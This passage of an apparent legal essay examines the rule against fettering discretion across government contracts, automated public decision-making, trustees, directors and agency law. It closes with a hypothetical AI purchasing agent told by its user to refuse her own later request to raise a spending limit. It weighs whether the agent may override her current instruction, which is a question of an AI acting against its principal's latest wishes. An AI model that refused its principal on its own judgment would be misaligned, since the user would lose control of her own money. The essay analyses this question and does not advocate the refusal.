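On this reading, the regulators had in effect insured the thrifts against a change in the rules. They had not promised to keep the rules the same, just as a fire insurer does not promise that a house won't burn down. The developer in *Pacific National Investments* made a similar argument in Canada and lost by one vote.

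The argument is persuasive on the facts of *Winstar*, because no sensible buyer would have taken on a thrift's debts if a change in the rules could ruin it the next day without compensation. It is less clear how far the argument extends, since almost any promise about future law can be recast as a promise to pay if the law changes. Chief Justice Rehnquist objected in dissent that this left very little of the unmistakability doctrine.

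By May 2012 the case had cost the government $2.28 billion, paid on about 125 claims, according to the Congressional Research Service. The thrifts had asked for $34.34 billion, and two cases were still unresolved. Congress legislated in 1989 without knowing whether it would have to pay anything, so these figures do not show whether a clear liability would have deterred it.

Damages can also fail to bring about a decision that everyone is waiting for. The Department of Energy agreed that in 1998 it would start collecting spent fuel from nuclear power companies, which paid it regularly to do so. Congress never authorised a permanent place to put the fuel. By August 2012 the companies had brought 81 claims and obtained $2.1 billion, but the fuel was still at their plants. The money came from a permanent Treasury fund for court judgments, so neither the department nor Congress had to find it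 in the annual budget.

### Ending a contract for convenience

Federal agencies can avoid many of these disputes by terminating a contract for convenience, which means ending it at any time without showing that the contractor did anything wrong. Agencies use this power mostly when they buy goods and services, and they usually write it into the contract.

The main difference from ordinary damages is that the contractor loses its profit on work it has not yet done. Suppose a company agrees to build a computer system for $10 million, expects to spend $9 million, and has spent $3 million when the agency cancels, having paid nothing. Ordinary damages would cover the $3 million spent and the whole $1 million of expected profit, or $4 million. After a termination for convenience, the company would get the $3 million, a third of its expected profit, and the cost of preparing its claim, or a little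 over $3.3 million.

The Congressional Research Service treats the federal government's power to cancel contracts as inherent in its sovereignty, even when a contract doesn't mention it. The authority for that view is somewhat weak. In the 1931 case it relies on, the Supreme Court referred to cancelling contracts "as required by the necessities of war", and later commentators dropped that qualification.

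Australian governments also use these clauses. Hogg thinks most government contracts don't need one to preserve the government's discretion, because it can already change course and pay damages. But a clause makes the amount it has to pay lower and easier to predict. A firm can try to charge more for accepting a clause, but this helps less if it depends on government work and can't afford to turn the contract down.

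### The terminations of 2025

Treating payment as the remedy for a broken contract assumes that the authority was otherwise entitled to change its mind. In 2025 the Trump administration ended contracts and grants across the federal government, and many of those affected argued that it was not entitled to do so.

Woolhandler, a law professor at the University of Virginia, focuses on medical research grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Unlike an ordinary government contract, a grant pays someone to do work that benefits the public rather than buying something for the government itself. Before 2025 the NIH generally ended grants early only for a specific cause, such as failure to comply with the terms, and followed set procedures. That year it abruptly ended grants worth about $800 million.

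The administration relied on guidance that allowed agencies to end grants when their priorities changed, and claimed discretion that courts could hardly review. Woolhandler objects that this would let the executive take over much of Congress's power over public spending. She accepts that termination for convenience gives officials more freedom over ordinary purchases, but even there they may not act in bad faith.

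A federal judge in Massachusetts blocked the grant terminations as arbitrary and capricious, which in American law means that the agency had not properly reasoned its decisions. In August 2025 the Supreme Court suspended his ruling on the terminations but left in place his ruling against the guidance documents. A majority thought claims about the terminated grants were probably contract claims, which belong in the Court of Federal Claims under the Tucker Act.

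The choice of court largely determines the remedy. The judge in Massachusetts could set a termination aside so that the research could continue. Under the Tucker Act, a claimant can normally get only money. Damages are a poor substitute for a grant, because a university makes no profit on a clinical trial and may struggle to prove a financial loss when it has to stop one. The patients in the trial have no contract with the government and would get nothing.

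Woolhandler argues that Congress meant ordinary federal courts to review disputes about grants, and that whichever court hears them should still ask whether the agency acted lawfully and gave proper reasons. She cites a suggestion from the group Governing for Impact that grant holders raise those issues in the Court of Federal Claims through the duty of good faith that the law implies into contracts.

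This shows a limit of the damages-only approach. Searle did not need to show that the Navy was wrong to change its training, and the judges had no reason to doubt that it could. The researchers, however, complained that the NIH had misused its power. If an agency can settle that complaint by paying damages, it can in effect buy permission to act unlawfully. Blackpool council could not have made its refusal to deal with a solicitor lawful by paying her. A court should therefore first ask whether the authority used its power properly, and treat damages as a sufficient remedy only if it did.

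### More trams for Marseille

In principle, French law lets a public authority change its contracts but requires it to compensate the other party. The leading case is *Compagnie générale française des tramways*, which France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, decided in 1910.

A company ran the trams in Marseille under a contract with the authorities. In 1903 the prefect, the central government's local representative, ordered it to run more trams in summer. The company replied that its contract already settled the service it had to provide. The Conseil d'État held that the prefect could require more trams because the public needed them, but that the company could claim compensation for the extra burden. Léon Blum, who advised the court on the case, reasoned that such a contract balances what the company has to do against what it can earn, so an authority that adds to the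 company's duties has to restore the balance.

Suppose the extra trams cost 1,000 francs a day to run and bring in 600 francs in fares. The authority owes the company 400 francs a day, but the company must run the trams even before it is paid, because passengers would suffer if it refused.

Lawyers argued for decades about whether the 1910 decision depended on a particular regulation governing tramways. The Conseil d'État confirmed the general power to alter administrative contracts in 1983, and the power is now part of the French code on public contracts. An authority may not use it to upset the overall balance of the contract or simply to cut the price it agreed to pay.

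An authority can also end a contract in the public interest. Unless the contract provides otherwise, the authority must then cover the other party's losses, including lost profit. The company with the $10 million computer system would normally get the full $4 million, not the $3.3 million it would receive after an American termination for convenience.

A French authority that uses these powers properly does not break its contract, unlike the Australian Navy, which broke its contract with Searle. This difference matters more to the authority than to the person receiving the money. A French official with a genuine public reason can respond to a new public need by paying compensation, without having to deny that the contract was valid or find an excuse for breaking it. Since 2011, French courts have been able to order the parties to resume a contract that was unlawfully terminated, after considering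 whether this would harm the public interest.

| Approach | Can the authority still use its power? | Can a court compel performance? | What does the authority pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract void as a fetter | Yes | No | Normally nothing for the broken promise |
| Damages-only approach (*Searle*) | Yes | Not if the order would fetter the power | Damages, unless they are large enough to be a fetter themselves |
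| US breach of contract | Yes | Generally no | Damages, unless a sovereign defence applies |
| US termination for convenience | Yes | Generally no | Costs so far, profit on work done and settlement costs |
| French change or termination in the public interest | Yes, within limits | Not if the authority acted lawfully | Extra costs after a change; losses and lost profit after a termination, unless the contract provides otherwise |

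## When an authority lets software apply its policy

In nearly all the cases so far, an official applied the policy and could have changed his mind after reading a letter. Public bodies now leave part of this work to software. *The Inscrutable Code?* (2025), an article on how courts scrutinise automated government, counts at least 55 automated systems that the British government has used, many of them poorly understood. In a speech, Sales (2025), a UK Supreme Court judge, cited a 2024 survey in which 70 per cent of government bodies were piloting and planning to use artificial intelligence.

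An authority can fetter its discretion by coding its policy into software that accepts only certain facts and giving no official the power to act on any others. It thereby decides in advance which facts will count for every later applicant. McCann (2023), in *Discretion in the Automated Administrative State*, argues that an algorithm is not itself a site of discretion, and that the danger lies in how automation changes the relationships between the people involved. A court would likewise judge the authority that set up the program.

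### How the August trader's reason gets lost

Suppose the street-trading council moves its licensing online and codes its policy on schools as a rule that refuses every pitch within a hundred metres of one. The August trader from the earlier example applies for a pitch eighty metres from a school, and her reason for an exception is that the school is shut that month. That reason can be lost at five points.

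1. **The form.** It asks where she will trade, what she will sell and when she wants to start. It does not ask which months she will work.
2. **The attachment.** She explains about August in a letter and uploads it. The system stores the letter but sends only the answers on the form to the next stage.
3. **The rule.** The program measures eighty metres and refuses. Even if the month had got this far, no line of code would use it.
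4. **The refusal.** A standard letter tells her that the pitch is too close to a school. It does not mention exceptions, so she may well give up.
5. **The review.** She telephones, and a clerk agrees with her. But he can only correct the address and run the check again.

The council could still correct the first four losses if the clerk could read her letter and grant the licence. Because he cannot, the council has fettered its discretion. Adding a box for "other information" would not help if nobody read what applicants wrote in it. In *Hippolyte*, Singh treated throwing a letter away unread as a fetter, and leaving one unread in a database is hardly different.

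### Fixed rules, learned models and automated advice

The legal test is fairly easy to apply to a program that follows fixed rules and sends out the result. An authority with a statutory discretion has fettered it if nobody can depart from the result, unless the legislature has authorised a strict rule. The evidence would be the form, the coded rules, the staff's permissions in the system and the record of overrides. Twelve thousand refusals without one override would suggest fettering, though less strongly if nobody had asked for an exception.

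A learned model works out from past cases how much weight to give each fact. Suppose the council trains one on 5,000 old applications, using distance, type of goods and past complaints. It might approve a pitch at eighty metres for a trader with no past complaints, so it looks more flexible than the flat rule. But if the month is not among its inputs, the August trader gets the same score as an otherwise identical trader who works all year. Adding the month might not help if only two of the 5,000 applications came from traders who worked only in August.

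If the model's answer is final, the council has probably still fettered its discretion, however many familiar facts the model weighs, because *British Oxygen* requires the council to listen to something new. No reported ruling seems to have settled the point. To check whether the model takes an unusual fact into account, a claimant could ask for the list of inputs, then have the council run her application twice with only that fact changed.

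Much of the legal writing comes from a time when public bodies mostly used scoring tools of this kind. Cobbe (2019), in *Administrative law and the machines of government*, thought it unclear how English administrative law would apply to machine learning, and examined how courts could review its use. Oswald, in *Algorithm-assisted decision-making in the public sector*, was more confident that long-standing rules on discretionary power could govern the new tools. A later thesis, *The application of judicial review doctrines to automated administration*, found that some of those rules adapt well to automation while others clash with it. The rule against fettering seems to adapt well, because a judge doesn't need to know how the program works inside to ask whether any new fact could have changed the result.

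Language models have since removed one of the technical limits. A council can now tell a model to read the trader's letter and make exceptions for good reasons, and the model might read more carefully than a hurried clerk. If the council instead tells it to refuse every pitch within a hundred metres, the letter makes no difference. Even with flexible instructions, the council would need to show that the Act allows software to make the decision. One question that automation raises, according to AUSPUBLAW's *Struggling to combat the code* (2025), is whether an administrative decision requires human thought.

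Cases in which software advises and an official decides are harder. A high rate of agreement does not prove a fetter, since the advice may be good. Suppose an official follows 990 of 1,000 recommendations, and 40 of the applicants raised a fact that the tool ignores. If her ten departures were all among those 40, she was evidently considering what applicants told her. If all ten corrected typing errors, the fact never led her to depart from the advice, and her record resembles the Home Office's in *AYA*, where officials never reopened a case because of new evidence. It would also help to know how long she spends on each file and whether she needs a manager's permission to disagree. The council could test her by inserting some wrong recommendations and counting how many she catches.

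An official can correct for what a tool leaves out only if she knows what that is. Under the *Tameside* duty, named after a 1976 House of Lords case, a decision-maker must take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer the right question. In *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, Huq (2026) argues that this duty may require an official who relies heavily on a tool to ask whether it is suitable and reliable, as well as checking the facts of the case. These tools include what Rebecca Williams and David Freeman Engstrom call "recommender" systems, which give officials risk scores or similar outputs.

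Writers disagree about how strictly courts should enforce this duty. At present, a judge intervenes only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with the inquiries made. According to Huq, the textbook author Paul Craig doubts that this is enough and suggests closer review where AI threatens fundamental rights. Huq would keep the present test, because what a reasonable authority needs to know already depends on how heavily it relies on the tool. Judges would have less to do under Huq's approach, but the authority would initially decide how closely to examine a system it may have paid a lot for.

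### Chinook and the missing spreadsheets

Canadian judges have dealt with the argument most directly, in cases about Chinook, software that immigration officers use to process visa applications. The government built it on Microsoft Excel in 2018. It displays information from the main case file in columns and offers officers ready-made reasons for refusal, which they can adapt. *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* (Karas and Asadi, 2026) reports the immigration department's position that Chinook does not use AI to decide applications or recommend an outcome.

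The Federal Court case *Mehrara v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2024) concerned an Iranian woman who had a place on a master's course in management. She had run a production business until the pandemic halted it, and wanted to learn how to start another. An officer refused her a study permit, partly because the course did not seem a logical next step. According to the file, the officer had help from software called Chinook.

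Mehrara argued that Chinook had fettered the officer's discretion. Her lawyers pointed out that the officer had not produced the training manuals and had sworn a statement resembling a colleague's, and they calculated how little time the officer could have had for the file. Justice Battista called this speculative and refused to drop the usual presumption that an officer has considered all the evidence. Mehrara still won, because the officer had not explained why she rejected a detailed study plan.

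The judge was more cautious about another tool, which scans applications for patterns linked to past fraud and other problems. Its findings can lead to risk indicators that appear in Chinook. He accepted that these indicators could raise concerns about bias, but Mehrara's file had no risk indicators. He also warned that deleting all Chinook material every day, as the department does, might not be best practice, especially where an application carries risk indicators.

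Courts decided earlier Chinook cases similarly. In two 2023 cases, *Haghshenas* and *Raja*, the applicants lost because they could not connect the software to a specific error. The applicants in *Safarian* and *Khosravi* won that year because the officers' reasons were illogical or did not engage with the study plan. The judge in *Khosravi* noted that a decision may be unreasonable if a tool gives the officer a truncated view of the application, but he did not find that Chinook had caused the error.

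These rulings make fettering by software hard to prove, because the applicant has to show what the tool did and the department deletes the records. Judges can partly overcome this by reading the officer's reasons, which will show whether she dealt with an important fact. If she didn't, the applicant can win a new decision, but the next officer may use the same tool in the same way. The rulings also give little guidance on software that recommends a refusal.

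No reported UK case appears to hold that a program fettered a discretion. The eVisa claimants came closest to such a ruling, but Eyre treated the electronic format as a means of using the power. A 2020 Court of Appeal case concerned universal credit, the main working-age benefit. The largely automated calculation of the benefit counted two salaries in one month when an employer paid early because of a weekend. The court ruled for four working mothers because it was irrational for the minister not to fix this, so it did not need to apply the rule against fettering.

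South Africa's High Court ruled against a similar system in January 2025. The social security agency wanted to take applications for a hardship grant only online, according to Wits University's *Human rights implications of using algorithms for social grants* (2026). The court struck down several of the grant's regulations as unconstitutional, which is a different ground from fettering. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) reports that the court also found the automated vetting unconstitutional, and that the government has appealed.

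### A letter that was not a decision

Australian judges have considered whether an automated output is a decision at all. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a tax officer entered details into a template system, which produced a letter that appeared to let Pintarich off the interest on his tax debt if he paid a lump sum by a set date. He paid, and the tax office then said it had never decided to waive the interest. Two of the three appeal judges agreed, because a decision requires somebody to reach a conclusion by a mental process, and the officer had reached none about the interest. Justice Kerr dissented because he thought the legal meaning of "decision" had to keep up with automation.

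If the majority's reasoning applies to a fully automated refusal, the authority may not have decided the application. Huggins (2021) argues that judges and legislators need to adapt the law so that people can still contest automated decisions. Australia's Parliament has changed the law for some powers. The Migration Act, for instance, treats the output of an approved computer program as the minister's own decision.

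### The right to reach a human

The UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* rewrote the rules on automated decisions in the UK GDPR, the main data protection law. The new rules have been fully in force since 5 February 2026. They apply when an organisation uses personal data to make a decision with a legal or similarly significant effect on someone, without meaningful human involvement. The organisation must tell the person about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it.

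The data protection regulator, the ICO, gives more detail in its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026). The reviewer should have the discretion and authority to change the result, and should consider any new evidence the person sends. A clerk who can only correct an address would not meet this standard. The organisation must normally act on a request within a month.

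The rule against fettering can fill gaps in the safeguards. The safeguards protect individuals, so a company like British Oxygen could not use them. As Huq points out, they also exclude decisions with meaningful human involvement. But an authority that relies on this exception has to show that its officials really decide. Another part of the draft guidance, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), says the official should assess each decision before it takes effect, and should have the power to change it and enough training to understand the system's limits. Similar evidence would help the authority defeat a fettering claim. Ministers can, however, make regulations specifying what counts as meaningful involvement.

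The draft also suggests that a system makes no decision of its own when it only applies a rule that a human has set, such as which payment cards a business accepts. On that view, the safeguards might not cover the council's coded hundred-metre rule, although it is the clearest example of a fetter. The ICO may not intend this, since it lists refusing a licence as a decision with legal effect. In November 2026, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described its guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming.

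In Canada, a Treasury Board directive requires federal departments to complete a questionnaire that places a system at one of four impact levels. At the upper two levels, a human must make the final decision. Departments must also tell people how to challenge the result. Daly's *Accountable Automated Decision-making* describes the directive as non-binding soft law, so an applicant may struggle to enforce it in court.

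Australia's latest reform is narrower. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act must explain in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions they make with computer programs and what personal information the programs use. The reform does not itself give anyone a right to a human reviewer.

### Fewer bad exceptions

There is a good case for letting software handle ordinary applications. In *Information Law and Automated Governance*, Sales (2023) argued that software can apply rules consistently, which matters when an authority makes very many decisions, and can leave a record that helps to explain them. Software is also fast. According to the Ontario Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence in immigration practice*, Canada's immigration system may approve some categories of application without an officer's review, but an officer must still review refusals.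 An approved applicant has no need to argue for an exception, though automatic approval can miss an unusual reason to refuse.

Software can also reduce the number of wrong departures from a policy. In the earlier invented example, strictly applying the policy produced 50 errors in 1,000 cases, while letting an official depart from it produced 67 or 68. Suppose software applies the policy and the official hears only the 100 people who ask for an exception, including 40 of the 50 whom the policy treats wrongly. If she corrects three in five of those 40 cases, as before, she removes 24 errors. If she wrongly departs from the policy in 5 per cent of the other 60, she adds 3, which leaves 29 errors in total.

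English law allows this arrangement, because an authority does not have to search for reasons that applicants have not raised. But it works only if people with good reasons come forward. If only 10 of the 50 were among the 100 who asked, she would correct 6 cases and add 4 or 5 errors, leaving 48 or 49 errors, hardly better than the strict policy. The council could improve on that quite cheaply by stating in its refusal letter that a person will consider exceptions and explaining how to ask for one.

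## Trustees, company directors and private principals

A council holds its licensing power for the public, but private people also hold powers for others. Trustees manage property for its beneficiaries, and directors must run a company in its interests. Courts limit how far either can commit themselves in advance, though they give directors much more freedom. The rule against fettering therefore applies to private people who hold powers for others, but not to those who hold a power only for themselves, such as the owner of a house.

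### Promises about a family's land

In a discretionary trust, the trustees choose which members of a group get money or property, and how much. No member has a right to a particular sum. Each can only expect the trustees to consider her, much as a firm asking for a grant can only expect the minister to consider its request.

Suppose a widow leaves £600,000 for her three grandchildren and tells her trustees to divide it as they think fit when the youngest turns 25. The trustees soon promise half of it to the eldest, who wants to open a restaurant. Eight years later the youngest is too ill to work. If the promise bound the trustees, they would have to give the eldest £300,000 regardless of the illness. But the widow chose not to fix the shares herself so that the trustees could decide later, with more information.

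Trustees may not promise how they will use a discretion. Professional Planner's *The little-known rule with huge implications for self-managed super funds* (2014) quotes a trusts textbook's explanation that trustees need to be "properly informed of all relevant matters" when they come to use the power. The article's example is a member of a small Australian pension fund who agrees with the trustee that his spouse will receive his pension after he dies. The agreement might not bind the trustee, although most people would assume that it does.

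Lord Browne-Wilkinson's objection to deciding "now for then" also applies to private property. Trustees may not adopt rigid policies either. *Prohibition on fettering of trustee decision making not absolute* (Burgess, 2024) quotes a 2022 Australian ruling that a trustee must consider each decision as it arises and may not adopt "a universal rule".

Burgess also quotes a 2001 ruling, based partly on an English case of 1875, that a court will not enforce a trustee's agreement about how he will use a power, but that the trustee may owe damages for breach of contract. Trust lawyers thus had something like the damages-only approach long before *Searle*. But trustees are normally personally liable on their contracts, while taxpayers pay a government's damages.

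The English High Court set out the trustees' rule, and an important limit on it, in *Fielden v Christie-Miller* (2015). In 1967 Charles Christie-Miller put land at Swyncombe in Oxfordshire into a trust. Stephen Christie-Miller later claimed one of the trust's properties, or at least the right to live there rent-free until both he and his wife had died. According to Stephen, a trustee said in 1994 that he and his family would benefit from the family's estates after Charles's son and the son's wife died. Stephen also said that, a year later, two of the three trustees told him to pay for additions to the property himself because he was next in line for it.

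He relied on proprietary estoppel, a doctrine that can stop an owner from going back on an assurance about property after someone has reasonably relied on it to their detriment. The current trustees asked the judge, Sir William Blackburne, to dismiss this claim without a trial, arguing among other things that trustees cannot bind themselves in advance.

Blackburne accepted the rule but held that it did not defeat the claim. In his view, it only invalidates a commitment to use a power, or not to use it, in a given way. A court could give Stephen an interest in the property, or simply make sure that he did not lose by relying on what he was told. The trustees would then be unable to use their power over that property, to that extent, but nobody would be forcing them to use it in a particular way. (Stephen had not won yet. He still had to show that the trustees who spoke to him had authority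 to speak for the others.)

Forcing trustees to use a power differs little from taking it away. If Stephen got the property, the trustees could not give it to anyone else, whatever had happened since 1995. I think the better explanation is that he said he had relied on the trustees' word to his detriment, much as Pamela Coughlan left her hospital because of what the health authority told her.

Australian judges took the same approach in *Pamplin v Irwin* (2024). Two brothers transferred assets to their mother in 2002, and a new company became trustee of a trust (Supreme Court of New South Wales, 2024). Burgess explains that the parties had agreed orally beforehand how the trustee would treat the assets, and that the trustee knew this. The courts held that the trustee had to give one beneficiary at least half of any income or capital it distributed, unless that beneficiary agreed otherwise,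 but could still consider everyone else. One of the three appeal judges was Andrew Bell, who had given the main judgment in *Searle*.

### A football club changes sides

Directors also have to act in good faith in the interests of their company. But a company could hardly trade if its board could reconsider every contract when the time came to perform it.

In *Thorby v Goldberg* (1964), the High Court of Australia considered an agreement between a company's members for a transaction that required its directors to take certain steps later. The defendants argued that the agreement was illegal because it dictated how the directors would use powers they held for the company's benefit. Justice Kitto answered that for many transactions the proper time for directors to use their discretion is when they negotiate the contract. He gave the example of a sale of land. A board that sells a warehouse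 in March must decide then whether the sale is good for the company, and it can't refuse to hand over the warehouse in June because someone has offered more. If the directors honestly believe a contract is in the company's interests when they make it, they may bind themselves to do whatever the contract requires.

The English Court of Appeal adopted this rule in *Fulham Football Club v Cabra Estates*, reported in 1994. A subsidiary of Cabra, a property company, owned the club's ground, Craven Cottage, and wanted to replace it with homes. Hammersmith and Fulham council wanted to buy the ground compulsorily and keep football there. The directors of the company that ran the club supported the council until two days before a public inquiry opened in January 1990.

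The directors then changed sides. The Estates Gazette law report *Fulham Football Club Ltd and others v Cabra Estates plc* records that the developer agreed to pay their company £2 million immediately and another £9 million or more if the club left and the homes got planning permission. In return, the directors promised to use their powers to stop the company from opposing any application to redevelop the ground and, if asked, to have it write in support. The promise was to last seven years, or until the developer got permission for a major development.

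The government rejected both schemes. The developer applied again, and by the time a second inquiry opened in June 1992, the directors had decided that its plans were bad for the club. They asked the courts to free them to give evidence against the plans. The trial judge did so, though not because of their duties as directors. The Court of Appeal reversed his decision. It held that the directors had not improperly fettered their discretion, because they had made their promise as part of a deal that brought the company substantial benefits. It also refused to find an unwritten term releasing the directors whenever the promise conflicted with their duties to the company.

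No promise to the developer could oblige the directors to give false evidence or prevent them from answering a witness summons. The judges also saw no objection to a letter of support that said the company was writing it because of the undertaking, though this would presumably have made the letter much less persuasive.

Kitto's reasoning applies better to the sale of a warehouse than to Craven Cottage. In 1990 the directors had not seen the plans the developer would later submit, so they can hardly be said to have already exercised their discretion over them. A stronger reason to hold the directors to their promise is that the company received £2 million partly because they agreed to stay on the developer's side. If they could have changed sides again, the next developer would have offered such a company much less.

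The trial judge had relied on the agreement of all the company's shareholders to the undertaking. The Court of Appeal was unhappy with this because a company is more than the sum of its shareholders, and directors must also consider its creditors and employees. So directors hold their powers for others even when they and their associates own the whole company.

Parliament later wrote the directors' rule into section 173 of the *Companies Act 2006*. A director must exercise independent judgment, but he does not breach this duty by following an agreement "duly entered into by the company" that restricts how directors will use their discretion in future, or by acting in a way that the company's constitution authorises. In its official notes to the Act, the government still starts from the position that directors must not fetter their future discretion and treats these two cases as exceptions.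 *Directors' duty to exercise independent judgment* (*Company Lawyer*, 2017) examines how *Thorby* influenced the section.

The wording of section 173 does not quite fit the facts of the Fulham case, because the company did not sign the letter containing the directors' promises. But the company did sign the main agreement, and the Court of Appeal treated the two documents as parts of one transaction, so a judge applying the section would probably reach the same result.

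Kitto's argument resembles Pennycuick's about the Wolverhampton airfield, which was that an authority uses its discretion, rather than fettering it, when it grants a right over its land. The same argument would not protect the trustees who promised half the widow's money to her eldest grandchild, because the widow wanted them to use their discretion when the youngest was 25. A company, by contrast, needs a board that can make deals other people will rely on. Even trustees can bind themselves when the power they are using calls for it. Trustees with a power to sell land, for example, use it by signing a contract of sale, which a court can enforce against them.

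### Taking back an agent's authority

Someone who holds a power only for herself can give up future choices without this difficulty. A homeowner can sell her neighbour an option to buy her house for £300,000 at any time in the next two years. If the house is worth £400,000 when he takes up the option, a court will normally order her to sell at the agreed price. She was free to make a bad decision about her own house, and she did not owe anyone a fresh decision later.

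A private person has limited freedom to give up control of an agent. An agent acts on behalf of another person, called the principal, and can make contracts that bind the principal. The principal can generally withdraw the agent's authority even if they agreed by contract that it would be irrevocable, but has to pay damages if the withdrawal breaks the contract.

Sumption (2016), in *Bailey and another v Angove's PTY Limited*, explained the rule for a unanimous UK Supreme Court. An agent can commit the principal as if the principal had agreed in person, so the relationship depends on confidence and loyalty. Courts do not force people to remain in such a relationship, but they would in effect be doing so if an agent could continue to act after the principal had dismissed him.

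Angove's, an Australian winemaker, sold wine in Britain through an agent, D&D Wines. D&D went into administration, a form of insolvency, on 21 April 2012, when two British retailers still owed A$874,928.81 for Angove's wine. Two days later Angove's ended D&D's authority to collect the money. D&D's liquidators wanted to collect it anyway, keep the commission, and leave Angove's to claim the rest alongside D&D's other unsecured creditors.

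At the 5 per cent commission Sumption mentions, D&D was protecting a claim to about A$44,000, while Angove's could lose most of the other A$831,000. The Court of Appeal had ruled for the liquidators because it thought the contract implied that D&D could keep collecting after the agency ended. Sumption held that an implied term was not enough, because authority is normally revocable even if both sides have expressly agreed that it is not.

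There is an exception when the authority secures an interest of the agent's own. The parties must have agreed that the authority is irrevocable, although a court can infer this, and they must have intended it to secure either a right the agent has in property or a debt owed to him. In an 1830 case, for example, a landowner gave his creditor a power of attorney (a formal authority to act for him) to sell land and pay off the debt from the proceeds. The landowner could not withdraw the power while the debt remained.

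An agent's hope of earning commission is not an interest of this kind. If it were, almost no agent could be removed. A debt for commission he has already earned can be one, if the parties meant his authority to secure it. D&D had earned its commission, but it could recover the money in other ways. Nothing in the contract suggested that the parties meant its role in collecting payments to secure the commission, and they had agreed that either could end the contract if the other became insolvent.

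Sumption thought that a genuine agent can have a personal stake that makes his authority irrevocable. By giving the agent that stake, the principal has accepted less than undivided loyalty, which removes the main reason for letting the principal dismiss him. Sumption disagreed with a leading textbook that confined the exception to people who are agents only in name and use the authority only for their own benefit.

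American law is similar, according to the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), a summary of the common law that American judges often consult. Under section 3.10, a principal can revoke an agent's authority "notwithstanding any agreement" between them, and the revocation takes effect when the agent has notice of it. The section excepts what section 3.12 calls a power given as security, which protects a property right or secures a duty separate from the ordinary duties a principal owes an agent. The Restatement treats this power as distinct from an agent's ordinary authority, though the same person can hold both. In this it is closer to the textbook's view than Sumption's account is.

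### Selling the boat on Friday

Suppose an owner wants to sell her boat and has already backed out of two sales at the last minute. A buyer makes an offer of £40,000 that is open until Friday evening. On Monday the owner tells her broker, who will earn a commission of £2,000, "Sell on Friday, and ignore me if I call to stop you." On Thursday she calls and tells him not to sell.

The broker must not sell. His principal's call withdraws his authority as soon as he hears it, and what she said on Monday can't prevent that. The Restatement also requires an agent to stay within his authority and obey the principal's lawful instructions. Monday's instruction was lawful too, but her call replaced it.

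Under the Restatement, he has authority as her agent to sell if, when he acts, he reasonably believes from what she has told him that she wants him to. Her warning on Monday that a call like this would only be nerves may help him interpret an ambiguous call. If she says only that she feels sick about selling, he can remind her of Monday and ask whether she wants to cancel. But if she says that she remembers what she told him and still doesn't want to sell, he can no longer reasonably believe that she wants him to.

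If the broker sells the boat on Friday anyway, the owner can complain. But she may still have to hand it over if she had told the buyer that the broker could sell it, because an agent's apparent authority lasts until the buyer can no longer reasonably believe in it. She could then claim her loss from the broker, which would be about £6,000 if somebody else had offered her £46,000 on Thursday.

If the broker obeys the owner's call, he can complain only if she broke a promise to him. Her instruction on Monday was for her own benefit and probably gave him no right to make the sale. If she had promised him the sale in return for a lower rate of commission, he could claim damages, perhaps the £2,000 he would have earned, but he still could not sell the boat. The buyer has no claim because nobody had accepted his offer. If boat prices collapse the following week, the owner can hardly sue the broker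 for obeying her, since by Friday he had no authority to sell.

The result changes if the owner owes the broker £8,000 and has agreed that he may sell the boat to recover the debt and that she cannot withdraw this permission. He may then sell on Friday despite her call. If she repays the £8,000 on Thursday, his power to sell ends because there is no debt left to secure.

It could also change if she had lost her mental capacity by Thursday, though being nervous about selling a boat is not a loss of capacity. The Restatement allows a principal to provide in writing that an agent's authority will survive her loss of capacity, so she can plan for a time when she can no longer decide for herself.

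In the ordinary case, the broker has to stop because the owner still controls him, not because she owes a duty to the public or anyone else. The Restatement makes that control part of the definition of agency. She needs no reason for changing her mind, whereas a council that goes back on a promise has to justify itself. Her instruction on Monday was also valid, unlike the promise by the widow's trustees. If she had not called, the broker could have sold the boat on Friday, and no one, including her, could have objected that she had decided too soon.

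## An AI agent told in advance to ignore its principal

The boat owner's broker had to obey her call on Thursday, whatever she had told him on Monday. People can now give instructions like Monday's to an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to act for a user by sending messages, placing orders and spending money.

Suppose a woman lets an AI agent manage her purchases and spend up to £300 a month without asking her. She collects antique lamps and has twice overspent at online auctions that close late at night. One morning she writes to the agent: "Tonight I will ask you to raise the spending limit. Refuse, whatever I say." At ten that evening she asks it to raise the limit to £1,000. She writes that her boiler has broken down and that the only engineer who can come tonight wants £650 before he sets out.

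If the agent refuses, she may spend a cold night because of an instruction she wrote with lamps in mind. But if it agrees and the boiler request turns out to be the kind she wanted it to ignore, it has failed to do the one thing she asked.

The boat owner wanted her broker to do less, but this user wants her agent to do more. The difference hardly affects the user's rights as a principal, since she can widen an agent's authority as freely as she can withdraw it, but it does affect how much harm a mistake causes. A broker who ignores the call sells a boat its owner wanted to keep, whereas if the agent ignores the evening message, nothing changes and the user can still pay the engineer with her own card. Refusing is more serious if the agent controls her only access to the money.

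### Her own money and her own lapse

The rule against fettering doesn't forbid the principal's morning instruction. Unlike a council, she holds her power for herself, so she owes nobody a fresh decision later. The homeowner who sells an option on her house is in the same position.

The principal may also have good reasons to bind herself. Gamblers ban themselves from casinos, and smokers ask friends to hide their cigarettes. These arrangements are useless if the casino or the friend gives in as soon as the person objects.

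Her foresight weakens the legal analogy further. Lord Browne-Wilkinson objected to deciding "now for then" because the person who decides early lacks facts that will matter later. But the lamp collector knew fairly precisely at breakfast that an auction would close that evening, that she would want a lamp, and that she would think of an argument for buying it. If that is what happens, she has learned nothing since breakfast and is only more excited. An agent that always prefers the latest message would discard her breakfast instruction, which was the most useful thing she told it.

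The argument that people should have a say in decisions about them doesn't settle this case either. In the public cases, an authority makes a policy and somebody else asks for an exception. Here the same woman did both. She had her say when she made the rule at breakfast, but she is also the person in the cold house at ten at night, and it is not obvious that she had more right to decide then than she has now.

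The argument from error applies best here. People who write general rules cannot foresee every case, and she was almost certainly not thinking about boilers when she wrote "whatever I say". So the law offers a sensible way to follow her instruction, but no reason to treat it as invalid.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

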